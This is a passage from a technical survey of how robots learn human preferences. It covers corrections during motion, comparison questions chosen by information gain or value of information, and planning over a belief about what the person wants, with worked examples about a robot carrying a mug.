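Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, wanted a robot arm to learn from a person's push while it was still carrying a mug. They started with a POMDP in which the preference weights θ are hidden and the person's pushes are observations, then simplified it until it ran in real time. In the longer journal version, Losey and colleagues explain that they had to simplify because the state contains a position and a speed for every joint plus every unknown weight, and POMDP solvers of the time could not get exact solutions within a second even on a four-dimensional toy problem.

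The first simplification, called QMDP, is to plan as if θ will become known at the next time step. It separates choosing actions from estimating θ, so the robot never acts in order to learn. The second is to plan one complete trajectory and follow it with a controller that behaves like a spring, so the person can push the arm off course. The third is to keep only the most probable θ.

To interpret the push, the robot bends its planned path ξ_R as described earlier and treats the result, ξ_H, as the path the person wanted:

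$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) \propto \exp\big(\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi_H) - \lambda \lVert \xi_H - \xi_R \rVert^2\big)$$

The second term penalizes effort, since people don't push further than they need to. The missing denominator is an integral over every path the person could have wanted. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate it by expanding around the planned path, which leaves a likelihood proportional to exp(θ · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]) as far as θ is concerned. With a Gaussian prior of variance α around the starting weights, the most probable θ after each push is

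$$\hat{\theta}^{\,t+1} = \hat{\theta}^{\,t} + \alpha\,\big[\Phi(\xi_H^t) - \Phi(\xi_R^t)\big]$$

This is the maximum-entropy gradient, except that it uses the planned path instead of the expected one. Suppose a push raises the clearance feature from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers the speed feature from 0.9 to 0.7. With α = 0.5, the weight on clearance rises by 0.2 and the weight on speed falls by 0.1. The robot then replans the rest of the route.

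Under these approximations, the full belief would be a Gaussian whose centre moves with every push and whose variance stays at α. The most probable θ is then also the mean, so the linear argument applies and the robot loses nothing by keeping one number per weight. But the approximations fix the variance in advance, so we can't conclude from them that a better-calculated variance would have been useless.

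Bajcsy and colleagues tested the update with ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, and a seven-jointed arm. In each of three tasks, the arm carried a cup but tilted it, held it too high above the table, or passed it over a laptop. Participants pushed the arm to correct it, twice per task with the learning robot and twice with one that yielded to the push, then returned to its original path.

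Participants used less force on the learning robot (F = 86.29) and spent less time interacting with it (F = 75.52), and it ended up closer to the desired behaviour (F = 21.85), all with p < 0.0001. These tests have 116 degrees of freedom, so they seem to treat 120 attempts by ten people as independent, which probably makes the p-values too small. The survey analysis doesn't have this problem and also shows large differences. On a seven-point scale, the score for how well the robot understood what the participant wanted rose from 1.70 to 5.10, and the score for collaboration rose from 1.80 to 4.80. Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable.

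As in the QuickLAP study, the experimenters chose the preference and showed it to participants. They also compared their robot with one that learned nothing, so the study supports learning from pushes but doesn't test whether a single estimate is enough. Losey and colleagues did test that in a simulation with two possible values of θ. Normalized regret, a measure of the reward lost through not knowing θ, was 0.62 with the single estimate and 0.55 with a full belief. They call the difference negligible next to the gap between learning and not learning. However, the full-belief robot also used QMDP and never acted to gather information, so the simulation leaves out one of the main uses of a belief.

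A push can also teach the robot something the person didn't intend. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted the cup nearer the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. A robot that updated every weight needed corrections at 5.24 time steps on average, partly to undo what it had wrongly learned. One that updated only the weight of the feature that had changed most needed them at 3.56. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two robots did equally well.

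### A belief about goals, one estimate of preferences

A robot can track its uncertainty about a person's goal while keeping a single estimate of their preferences. Van der Spaa and colleagues separate a person's intention, meaning their current goal, from their preference about how to get there. In their study, a person and a robot arm carried a clothes hanger together between three hanging points. The robot kept a probability for each destination and a single set of preference weights, which it adjusted after each trip with one step along the maximum-entropy gradient.

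The linear argument gives a reason for this split, since weights can be averaged but a point halfway between two hooks is not a useful target. The robot lost 1 for an action the person had to counteract and 0.33 for waiting when it could have helped. If it looks only one step ahead, it should therefore act when it is more than about two-thirds sure of being right. In practice, it learned to wait where the routes to different hooks separated.

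Twenty-four people, aged 19 to 77, chose their own way of moving the hanger. This tests preference inference better than assigning preferences would, although participants had to pick from a few discrete movements. Compared with a robot that repeated the person's last action in the same situation, participants said the learning robot made the task easier (p = 0.006), supported them in going where they wanted (p = 0.007) and understood their preferences better (p = 0.035). However, they did not exert less force with it. Many found its straight-line movements unnatural, and in general the more active the robot was, the more force the sensors registered.

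With a single estimate, the robot also lost some of what it had learned. In its model, the preferred movements on the way to one hook became less likely after trips to the other hooks, and the robot had no measure of confidence to protect earlier learning.

The copying robot did better on only one of the nine trips, when the person headed for the same hook as the last time they started from that point. A robot may not need a preference model if the situations it will face resemble those it has already seen.

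### Copying behaviour

Imitation learning trains a policy to do what people did in the same situation, without inferring why they did it. In the lecture *Sources of human feedback*, Bajcsy describes the same choice between imitating behaviour and learning a reward function when predicting people's movements. A model fitted directly to behaviour can capture details that a reward function leaves out, but it fails more easily in situations unlike its training data. A learned reward can carry over to new situations. For example, a robot that has learned to keep a mug low over one table will keep it low over the next, because its reward function gives height the same weight at both.

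Large robot policies now rely heavily on imitation. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, which can include a preference, and output movements. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these models follow such preferences in 312 simulated tasks, with preferences such as keeping away from a particular object or putting a mug down with its handle facing outward. Current models struggled to do this without further training. Training on demonstrations helped, but the models still had difficulty applying preferences to new tasks and handling conflicting preferences. The benchmark gives every preference in words, so it doesn't test whether a model can infer one that nobody has mentioned.

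### Tuning a policy on comparisons

Another way to avoid a separate reward model is to train the policy on people's choices between two behaviours. The usual method, direct preference optimization, comes from work on language models. *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives its starting point, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty, of strength τ, for moving away from a reference policy π_ref. The best policy for that objective makes each behaviour more likely in proportion to exp(r/τ), so the reward can be read back from the policy:

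$$r(\xi) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(\xi)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\xi)} + \text{constant}$$

Putting this into the Boltzmann formula for a comparison removes the constant, because it is the same for both options:

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(\xi_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\xi_1)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(\xi_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\xi_2)}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function. Training adjusts π directly to make the recorded choices probable.

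The policy still contains the preference model. Suppose the reference policy takes each mug route half the time and the tuned policy takes the detour 80 percent of the time. With τ = 1, the implied reward gap between the routes is ln 4, or about 1.39, as in the maximum-entropy example. The method also relies on the same assumption about noisy choice, so an error in the human model does as much damage here as in other methods.

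Roboticists have adopted the method mainly because it is simpler to run. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) argues that training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning on it scales badly in robotics. It describes a variant that needs only a good-or-bad label for each attempt. *RoDiF* (2026) applies direct tuning to diffusion policies, which produce a movement by refining random noise.

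But people often find it hard to say which of two attempts was better overall when one was faster and the other more careful. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets people name their own criteria and compare two attempts on each one. The method trains a reward model that scores any named criterion, then a policy that takes target scores as input. Across four real tasks and two simulated ones, it beat methods using success labels or overall preferences by 38 percentage points. A user can change the target scores later without retraining. The robot then doesn't have to infer how the user weighs speed against care, but the user has to know their own preference and specify it.

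### Keeping the person's options open

A robot might also help someone without modelling what they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *AvE* that the robot should increase the person's *empowerment*, which is their ability to control their surroundings. They were concerned that inferring a goal is hard when there are many possible goals, or when the robot's list of them leaves out the right one.

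Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure empowerment by how much the person's current action a reveals about a future state s⁺:

$$I(a; s^{+} \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s^{+} \mid s, a)}{P(s^{+} \mid s)}\right]$$

If someone at a junction turns left or right equally often and ends up in a different room each time, the measure is log 2, or about 0.69. If a crate blocks the right-hand corridor and both choices lead to the left-hand room, the measure is zero. A robot that maximizes the measure moves the crate without knowing which room the person wants. To estimate the measure, the robot learns two predictors of the future, only one of which is given the person's action, and uses the difference between them as its reward.

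Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, empowerment gives a lower bound on the average reward of a Boltzmann-rational person. The proof assumes that the person could eventually reach every state and that their possible reward functions are spread uniformly over the states. The second assumption is strong because it amounts to assuming the robot has no idea what people tend to like.

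The method was tested in simulated kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, with a partner trained to imitate people. In the most cramped layout, it scored 91, compared with 39 for a reward-inference method and 69 for a robot acting at random. In the other two layouts, reward inference did about as well as random. With a baseline this weak, the results can't show that inferring rewards is a bad idea in general. The experiments also included no real people.

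Some goals also require giving up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of having a child, which limits the kinds of holiday a family can take but which an empowering assistant should not try to prevent. In the mug example, an empowering robot would probably protect the laptop for every owner, because a broken laptop limits what its owner can do. This would suit the cautious owner but annoy the hurried one.

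### Reward models that have seen only success

Many robotics groups still want a reward model, because reinforcement learning can improve a policy beyond the demonstrations it copied. Newer reward models score video of a robot on how well it carries out a written instruction. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three of them with human judgements of real robot attempts. The models ranked pairs of attempts as people did 72 to 77 percent of the time for picking up and placing objects, and 52 to 62 percent of the time for tool use. Guessing would give 50 percent. In one video, a robot told not to hit a bowl knocked a lid into it, and all three models still gave high rewards.

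Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which consists mostly of successes. Inverse reinforcement learning gets its bad examples from the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which covers everything the person could have done but didn't. A model that learns from video has no such list of alternatives, so somebody has to supply examples of failure. When Tian and colleagues gave one of the models written descriptions of failures, its rankings barely improved. Adding failure videos raised accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for the failures raised it by about 10 percent even on the hardest tasks.

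*RoboReward* (2026) reports a similar effect from artificial failures. Removing training videos that had been cut off before the task was complete raised the model's error from 0.845 to 1.075.

These errors matter more once a robot starts optimizing the score. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, used a reward model to improve π₀, a large imitation-trained policy, on three real tasks. On cup stacking, success fell from 45 to 5 percent. Because some cups were already stacked, the reward model scored the task as half done before the robot moved. Average success across the three tasks was 40 percent with the original reward model and between 60 and 73 percent after training it on failures. The failures came from robots, simulation or videos of human hands. With 20 trials per task, the differences between these sources are too small to rank them.

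### What a single estimate can't express

The main objection to all these systems is that their outputs don't show users what is uncertain. A policy that takes the detour 60 percent of the time might have learned from one owner whose choices vary, or from many owners, 60 percent of whom are cautious. In the second case it would be worth finding out which kind of owner the robot has, but the policy's output is the same in both. The reward model in the cup-stacking task also had no way to indicate that its estimate was a guess.

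One reply, which Tian and colleagues discuss, is that robotics should add uncertainty estimates afterwards instead of collecting failures. They answer that it is extremely hard to calibrate how often a model trained only on good behaviour wrongly rates bad behaviour as good. This seems right, and it applies to more than video models, because a probability attached to a reward is only as reliable as the evidence about what the person would have rejected.

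Defenders of the single estimate can also use the linear argument that if the robot has one decision to make and nothing more to learn, knowing what it is unsure of would not change what it does. This fits a robot arm halfway through a movement quite well, but it applies less before the movement starts, when the robot often could still learn something. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their tasks had two known features each, and they expect that a robot with more features to consider will have to gather information actively to work out what a push was meant to correct.

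## Second view: ask the person before acting

A robot arm that hasn't started moving can gather information by asking for it. It can show its owner two ways of carrying the mug and ask which is better. When the robot also works out which two would be most useful to show, the method is *active preference learning*. (A robot can also move in ways that prompt people to reveal their goals, without asking them anything.)

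Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) developed a version for autonomous driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They wanted an alternative to demonstrations and numerical ratings, because people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or the path of a robot arm with many joints, and hard to rate a movement with a number.

Comparisons teach a robot slowly. As Zhou and Bıyık (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, each answer gives at most one bit of information. Singling out one of the 100 million hypotheses in the coffee task would take at least 27 comparisons, even with a person who never made a mistake. The robot's choice of comparisons therefore matters a great deal.

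### Choosing what to ask

The robot repeats five steps:

1. It draws a sample of θ values from its belief, usually with a random walk like the one in PolicyWalk.
2. It generates many candidate pairs of trajectories.
3. For each pair, it uses the comparison likelihood to predict how a person with each sampled θ would answer, and combines the predictions into a score.
4. It shows the person the pair with the highest score.
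5. It updates its belief from the answer by Bayes' rule.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) scored 500,000 pairs of randomly generated trajectories this way. The robot chooses one question at a time because finding the best sequence of questions is generally too hard to compute.

Researchers disagree mainly about the score in step 3. Suppose the mug robot, with its original belief of 0.25 in "cautious" and β = 1, asks its owner, "detour or short route?" It assigns probability 0.42 to the answer "detour" and 0.58 to "short route." Hearing "detour" would raise its belief to 0.52 and hearing "short route" would lower it to 0.05, the same values as when it watched the owner.

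Sadigh and colleagues scored a question by the *volume* it removes. An answer multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of that answer under it, so the total weight shrinks. The score is the expected shrinkage, before the robot rescales the weights to add up to one:

$$\text{volume removed} = 1 - \sum_{q} P(q)^2, \qquad P(q) = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, P(q \mid \theta)$$

Here q is an answer. The mug question scores 0.49. Sadigh and colleagues proved a limit on how many questions the method needs. In simulated driving, the method found the right reward function faster than methods that didn't choose their questions.

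Bıyık and colleagues proposed *information gain* instead. It uses entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The score is

$$\text{information gain} = H(q) - \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, H(q \mid \theta)$$

The first term measures how unsure the robot is about the person's answer. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew θ, which is not zero because people answer noisily. For the mug question, the terms are 0.98 and 0.76 bits, so the gain is 0.22 bits. This is also how much the robot expects the answer to reduce the entropy of its belief about θ.

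The *value of information* is the expected improvement in the robot's decision:

$$\text{VOI} = \sum_{q} P(q)\, \max_{a} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta \mid q)\, R(a;\theta) \;-\; \max_{a} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, R(a;\theta)$$

If the robot doesn't ask, it takes the short route, and its expected reward is 0.75. Asking first raises the expected reward to about 0.99, so the question is worth 0.24. A perfectly reliable answer would raise it to 1.25 and be worth 0.5.

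| Question to the owner | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) | Value of information (reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour or short route, noisy answer | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Detour or short route, perfect answer | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Two identical detours | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Volume removed ranks these three questions in exactly the wrong order. The formula contains only the robot's forecast of the answer, so it can't show whether the answer is unpredictable because the robot doesn't know θ or because the owner is guessing. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with identical options always gets the highest possible score. They suggest volume removal worked in earlier studies only because the optimizers got stuck before finding such questions.

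Questions with nearly identical options are also a problem. In one example, a robot that doesn't know how fast to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second, asks whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. A reliable answer would rule out half of the robot's hypotheses, but nobody can reliably choose between speeds that close.

In tests with 100 simulated users on each of four tasks, information gain learned the reward faster than volume removal. Letting users answer "about equal" helped volume removal, but it was still slower. *Asking Easy Questions* also reports studies with 15 people using two simulators and 12 people using a real robot arm. Participants answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which, and found the information-gain questions easier. Those using the simulators also preferred the final behaviour that information gain produced. A longer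 study, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), reports the same advantage in simulation.

### When more uncertainty improves the decision

Information gain and value of information give similar numbers for the mug question, 0.22 and 0.24, but this is a coincidence. The belief starts with an entropy of 0.81 bits. The answer "short route" reduces the entropy to 0.29 bits, but the robot was going to take the short route anyway, so this answer has no value.

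The answer "detour" raises the entropy to almost 1 bit, the maximum for two hypotheses, so the robot is less sure what kind of owner it has than before it asked. But the belief has passed one third, so the robot changes its route. At the new belief, the detour is worth about 0.57 more than the short route. The owner gives this answer 42 percent of the time, so the whole value of the question is 0.42 × 0.57.

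*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard proof that an answer can't make the robot's decision worse on average, if the question is free and people answer as the model predicts. In the mug example, the expected rewards of the two routes, plotted against the probability p of "cautious", are straight lines that cross at one third. The robot takes the route with the higher expected reward, so the reward it expects traces a V with its lowest point at the crossing. An answer moves p up or down but leaves its average at 0.25. Because of the V shape, the average height at the two new values of p is never below the height at 0.25, and it is higher if those values lie on opposite sides of one third.

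A question is useless when neither answer can change what the robot does. Here that happens if p starts below about 0.13, because even the answer "detour" leaves it below one third, or if p starts above about 0.75, because even "short route" leaves it above one third. At p = 0.1 the information gain is still 0.11 bits, so a robot that tries to reduce its uncertainty would keep asking.

In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) make the related criticism that information gain treats uncertainty about every weight as equally important, even if some weights affect only a few trajectories and many combinations lead to the same behaviour. One alternative, which they credit to Wilde and colleagues, finds the two plausible values of θ where mistaking one for the other would reduce reward the most, and shows the person the best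 trajectory for each. This requires planning an optimal trajectory for every candidate θ.

Ellis and colleagues instead let the designer choose a function f(θ, θ′) that measures how closely two reward functions agree on what matters, such as how they rank trajectories. The best measure of success would be agreement with the person's true θ, but the robot doesn't know it. It therefore draws two values from its belief and looks for questions whose answers would leave only values that agree with each other:

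$$\text{score}(Q) = \sum_{q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\big[P(q \mid \theta)\, P(q \mid \theta')\, f(\theta,\theta')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\theta''}\big[P(q \mid \theta'')\big]}$$

This method beat information gain by up to 85 percent at learning rewards that carry over to new settings. For example, people might answer questions about simulated trajectories when the real robot will face different ones. If f covers the situations the robot will face, the method doesn't waste questions on others.

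### When to stop asking

Asking also takes people's time and attention. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for this from the information gain of each question and stop when even the best question scores below zero. They proved that this rule is optimal for their objective. Information has diminishing returns, so if no single question outweighs its penalty, no series of questions does either. But the designer has to decide how many bits of information justify a second of someone's time. Value of information avoids this choice because it is already in units of reward.

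However, the value of information doesn't always have diminishing returns. At p = 0.1, one question about the mug is worth nothing. But two "detour" answers would raise p to 0.54 and change the route, so asking two questions is worth about 0.09 if the owner's errors are independent. A robot that looks only one question ahead will therefore never ask the first.

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, used a one-question rule in a driving simulator. At each moment the car computed the value of asking its user to choose between two actions, such as speeding up and moving left, and asked only if that value passed a threshold. The rule is pessimistic in assuming that the car will never ask again, and optimistic in averaging, like QMDP, over policies computed as if θ were known. Myers and colleagues suggest that these two errors partly cancel, though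 this isn't guaranteed in other settings. The car scored better than one that asked at random or whenever it was uncertain, and it asked fewer questions.

### Starting from imperfect demonstrations

A robot can ask better questions if it already knows something about the person. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) argues that a robot should learn from demonstrations first and then choose its questions. But people can't attend to everything while demonstrating. Someone who carefully guides a mug around a laptop may forget to keep it away from the person sitting opposite. If the robot treats the demonstration as equally reliable for every feature, it has to use its first questions to correct what it wrongly learned.

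Merker and colleagues sort the features into three groups before the robot asks any questions. If the person handled a feature consistently in the demonstrations, the robot keeps what it learned. If a feature matters but the person neglected it, the robot discards its estimate and starts again from a flat distribution. If a language model classifies a feature as irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple, the robot concentrates its distribution for that feature's weight near zero. Nearly all the uncertainty then lies in the neglected features, so a robot that chooses questions by ordinary information gain will ask about them. The robot can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask them to focus on those.

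In simulation, this starting belief improved the reward of the robot's chosen trajectories by an average of 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten, compared with standard active learning. These averages are across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest improvement was 30.8 percent, after four questions in one combination.

Merker and colleagues then had twelve people teach a simulated coffee-carrying arm with and without the improved starting belief, and with and without the explanations, in all four combinations. Each person answered ten questions for each of two tasks in every combination. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward (F(1,11) = 126.68 for the starting belief and 71.92 for the explanations, both p < 0.001), and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest (p = 0.002). Explanations also made the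 questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload.

Participants didn't significantly prefer any of the four conditions, though. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked weighing all the features without help. The simulations showed a similar problem. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. If people consider only their distance from the mug, their answers can't show how much of that distance they would give up to protect the laptop.

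The user study also gave the robot the correct grouping of features, which a deployed robot would have to infer from the demonstrations and could get wrong. In simulation, wrongly labelling a well-taught feature as neglected made the robot perform worse until it had received enough answers to recover.

### Designing the options and the scene

A good scoring rule is little use if none of the candidate pairs is informative, and random movements of a robot arm rarely show a trade-off that anyone cares about. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates the options from the robot's belief about θ. The robot samples many values of θ, keeps a varied subset, plans the best trajectory for each, and scores the pairs by information gain. Each question then compares what the robot would do for two owners with different preferences.

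CRED also redesigns the scene, because feedback from a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous, as Larian and colleagues proved. The robot imagines different arrangements of objects and searches for the one that lets it ask the most informative question.

Tung and colleagues tested CRED with 25 people, who answered six questions per task with each of three methods. In the tabletop task, the median correlation between the learned and intended rewards was 0.97 with CRED, 0.75 with random trajectories in randomly varied scenes, and 0.51 with a method that generated trajectories from its average estimate of θ. For a delivery robot choosing between types of road, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. CRED's advantage in accuracy was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with random trajectories on the tabletop, where a few participants' results were far from the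 rest. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer.

This adds computing time, because CRED has to plan trajectories for many values of θ in every scene it considers. Even a simple version of information gain can be slow. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured 0.4 seconds per question with four features and 6.3 seconds with 32.

### Why informative questions can look like failure

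Another objection, from Dennler and colleagues, is that information gain can make a robot look as if it isn't learning. The most informative options have equal reward under the robot's current estimate, so it can't yet rank them, but they differ enough for the person to tell them apart.

Suppose there are two features, each trajectory is a point on the unit circle, and the robot's estimate of θ is (1, 0). The points (0, 1) and (0, −1) are as far apart as possible, and both have an estimated reward of 0. If the estimate is nearly right, the person's true reward for both is also close to 0, even though the robot could have shown (1, 0), which has an estimated reward of 1. The person therefore keeps seeing mediocre behaviour even as the estimate improves.

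Their alternative, CMA-ES-IG, keeps a set of candidate behaviours and shifts it towards those the person ranks highly. Before each question, it divides the set into clusters and shows the centre of each, so that the options are good but easy to tell apart. In simulation, the behaviours it showed had higher reward than those chosen by information gain, whatever the number of features. Information gain learned the weights more accurately with four or eight features, but less accurately with 16 or 32.

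Fourteen people used three methods to teach an arm how to hand them objects and a small tabletop robot how to gesture emotions. They rated CMA-ES-IG as adapting to them more than information gain did (5.18 against 4.48 on a scale from 0 to 8) and ranked it best overall, but didn't find it significantly easier to use than information gain. The real tasks had four and six learned features, and the simulations suggest that information gain is at least as accurate in that range. People may therefore have preferred the method that learned slightly less about them, because they could see the robot improving. Visible improvement matters in practice because a robot stops learning from its owner if the owner gives up on teaching it.

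### Asking, acting or waiting for a correction

A household robot told to "prepare an omelette for breakfast" could ask about almost anything. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR to decide whether a question is worth asking. A language model proposes a short list of hypotheses, in ordinary sentences, about what the user wants. It scores how well each one fits the conversation, and the rescaled scores serve as the belief. The system then simulates how a user who fits each hypothesis would answer each possible question, and how well it could act on the answer.

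If G(a; θ) is the reward for completing the task with action a, and C is the cost to the user of an action or message, the value of acting once on belief b is

$$R_{\text{act}}(b) = \max_{a} \Big[\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, G(a;\theta) - C(a)\Big]$$

If the user can reject the result and correct it, acting also provides information:

$$V_{\text{act}}(b) = R_{\text{act}}(b) + \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{act}}(b_{\text{cor}}) - C(\text{correction})\big]$$

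$$V_{\text{ask}}(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{act}}(b_{\text{ans}})\big] - C(\text{question}) - C(\text{answer})$$

Here b_cor and b_ans are the beliefs after a correction and after an answer. The extra term in the second line is zero when the user accepts the first result. REVOIR asks the user a question when V_ask is greater than V_act, and otherwise acts.

The mug example shows why acting first may be better than asking when corrections are easy. Suppose the owner always answers and corrects perfectly, and each answer or correction lowers the reward by c. Asking first gives an expected reward of 1.25 − c. If the robot instead sets off on the short route, a hurried owner says nothing, and a cautious one stops it and sends it round the laptop. Only one owner in four has to speak, so the expected reward is higher, at 1.25 − 0.25c.

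This changes if some corrections come too late and the coffee spills. With c = 0.1, asking is better once more than 15 percent of cautious owners fail to stop the arm in time. A robot should therefore ask more often when mistakes are hard to undo, even if its belief is the same.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a text simulation of cooking tasks in which each simulated user has hidden preferences such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 58.8 percent of preferences for the kinds of user in those examples and 56.0 percent for new kinds. A policy fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions.

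Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50 percent, so the examples account for a good part of its advantage. That result roughly matched a system that always asked, though REVOIR asked one eleventh as many questions. The results for the other systems come from the benchmark's original paper, and those systems had no reason to limit their questions.

In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the scoring rules more cleanly by changing REVOIR's objective to information gain and keeping the rest of the system. With one small language model, the information-gain version asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.54 for correctness, while the original reached 0.55 with fewer than six. When users could correct the answer, the information-gain version's best score was slightly higher (0.58 against 0.57), but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections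 per conversation, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR.

The proof that free information never hurts doesn't fully apply to REVOIR, because REVOIR represents its beliefs with a language model's rough scores rather than probabilities from a tested model of people. It also plans only one step ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only together. All of its users were simulated by language models. In 72 of 89 cases, people agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was acceptable. That is reasonable support for using simulated users on the factual questions, but it doesn't show how real people would react to a robot's questions in their kitchen.

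### Whose preferences the studies recover

In the user studies that report the most accurate learning, as in the QuickLAP study, the researchers told participants which preferences to express rather than asking for their own. Merker and colleagues told people to keep the mug upright, low, and away from the laptop and the person, then showed them three good trajectories. Tung and colleagues told people that the robot should avoid passing over electronics, or avoid asphalt roads. The researchers then checked whether the robot had recovered the reward they had in mind.

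Nobody knows a participant's true θ, so assigning a preference is the only way to measure the error directly. Differences between methods are still meaningful, because the same people followed the same instructions with each one. But the methods would probably perform worse in everyday use than the absolute numbers suggest, including the correlation of 0.97, because participants knew in advance which features mattered and in which direction. An owner at home might never have thought about how high a robot should carry a mug, or might change their mind after seeing the options.

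The assigned preferences were also easy to describe, since the researchers had explained them in words. A robot that understands speech could have heard the same sentence and skipped most of the questions. Comparisons should be most useful for preferences that people can recognize but can't easily describe, and these studies didn't test such preferences.

Measured accuracy can also suffer because participants were never told the exact reward used for scoring. In the delivery task, the intended reward treated asphalt as two and a half times as bad as the same length of grass, but participants heard only that the robot should avoid asphalt and that grass might use more energy. Someone who followed those instructions but minded grass more than the researchers had assumed would have lowered the measured accuracy, even if the robot had learned their preferences perfectly.

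Two of the studies let people teach their own preferences. Bıyık and colleagues first asked participants to rank the features, to encourage consistency, and later asked which of two learned behaviours suited them better. Dennler and colleagues relied on participants' ratings and rankings of the methods. These results show which method people liked more, but not how close either came to what they wanted.

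Researchers could get nearer to an answer by holding back some of each person's comparisons and testing whether the learned reward predicts them. Ellis and colleagues describe this as a common way to evaluate learned rewards, and it doesn't require knowing the true θ. Participants could bring their own preferences, and researchers could still measure accuracy. However, a robot could predict someone's answers about short video clips and still annoy them in everyday use.

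## Third view: plan with the whole belief

A robot that asks before acting separates learning from helping. The mug robot could also learn during the task, by starting to move and seeing whether its owner objects, or by waiting until the owner does something that reveals a preference. To compare these options with just carrying the mug, the robot can return to the POMDP and plan with its whole belief. It then treats helping, waiting and probing as actions and chooses between them with one calculation.

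The human model stays fixed throughout this calculation. (People who adapt their signals to the robot need the game of the fourth view.)

### Helping, waiting and probing

The standard trick, which Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018) describe in *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains*, is to treat the belief itself as the state of an ordinary MDP. The value of a belief b in physical situation x is then

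$$V(x,b) = \max_{a}\Big[\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,R(x,a;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid x,b,a)\,V(x',b')\Big]$$

Here x′ is the situation after action a, and b′ is the belief after the robot sees the person's response o. The first sum is the action's immediate value. The second is the value the robot can achieve later, including any gain from what it has learned.

Suppose the mug robot can start by edging towards the laptop, which reduces its reward by 0.1 because it takes time. A cautious owner reaches out to stop it 80 percent of the time, and a hurried one does so 10 percent of the time for some other reason. The robot starts with a belief of 0.25 that the owner is cautious. If the owner reacts, the belief rises to 0.73 and the robot takes the detour. If not, it falls to 0.07 and the robot takes the short route. The expected reward is 0.975, which is 0.4 from the first case plus 0.675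 from the second, minus the 0.1 for time. Taking the short route immediately has an expected reward of 0.75, so the robot should edge towards the laptop first. If doing so reduced the reward by more than 0.325, the robot should take the short route immediately.

The robot needs no separate rule for when to stop gathering information. If it looks far enough ahead, it can also find plans that one-step rules miss, such as asking two questions that are useful only together.

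Mangin, Roncone and Scassellati (2017), in *How to be Helpful?*, use a POMDP this way for a robot that helps someone assemble furniture. The robot can hold a part steady, bring tools, clear away what the person no longer needs, or wait. They gave it almost no sensing, so it can't see how far the work has got or what the person prefers. It uses the same calculation to choose between asking whether a step is finished and moving on without asking if the step is probably done.

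### Why exact plans are out of reach

Planning with the whole belief is difficult because the number of possible futures grows so quickly. If the robot has three actions and the human has three possible responses, each step has nine continuations, and ten steps have about 3.5 billion. For a controller that runs 30 times a second, ten steps cover only a third of a second.

Algorithms can avoid listing every future, but there are limits to how much this helps. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell cite a result by Fern and Tadepalli about an assistant that only suggests actions for a user to accept or reject. Even in that setting, choosing the best suggestion is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is efficient on every such problem. However, a simple greedy rule has bounded regret there.

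### Hindsight optimization

The cheapest approximation is QMDP, also known as hindsight optimization, which Bajcsy and colleagues used for learning from pushes. It averages the value that each action would have if θ became known at the next step:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,Q_{\theta}(a)$$

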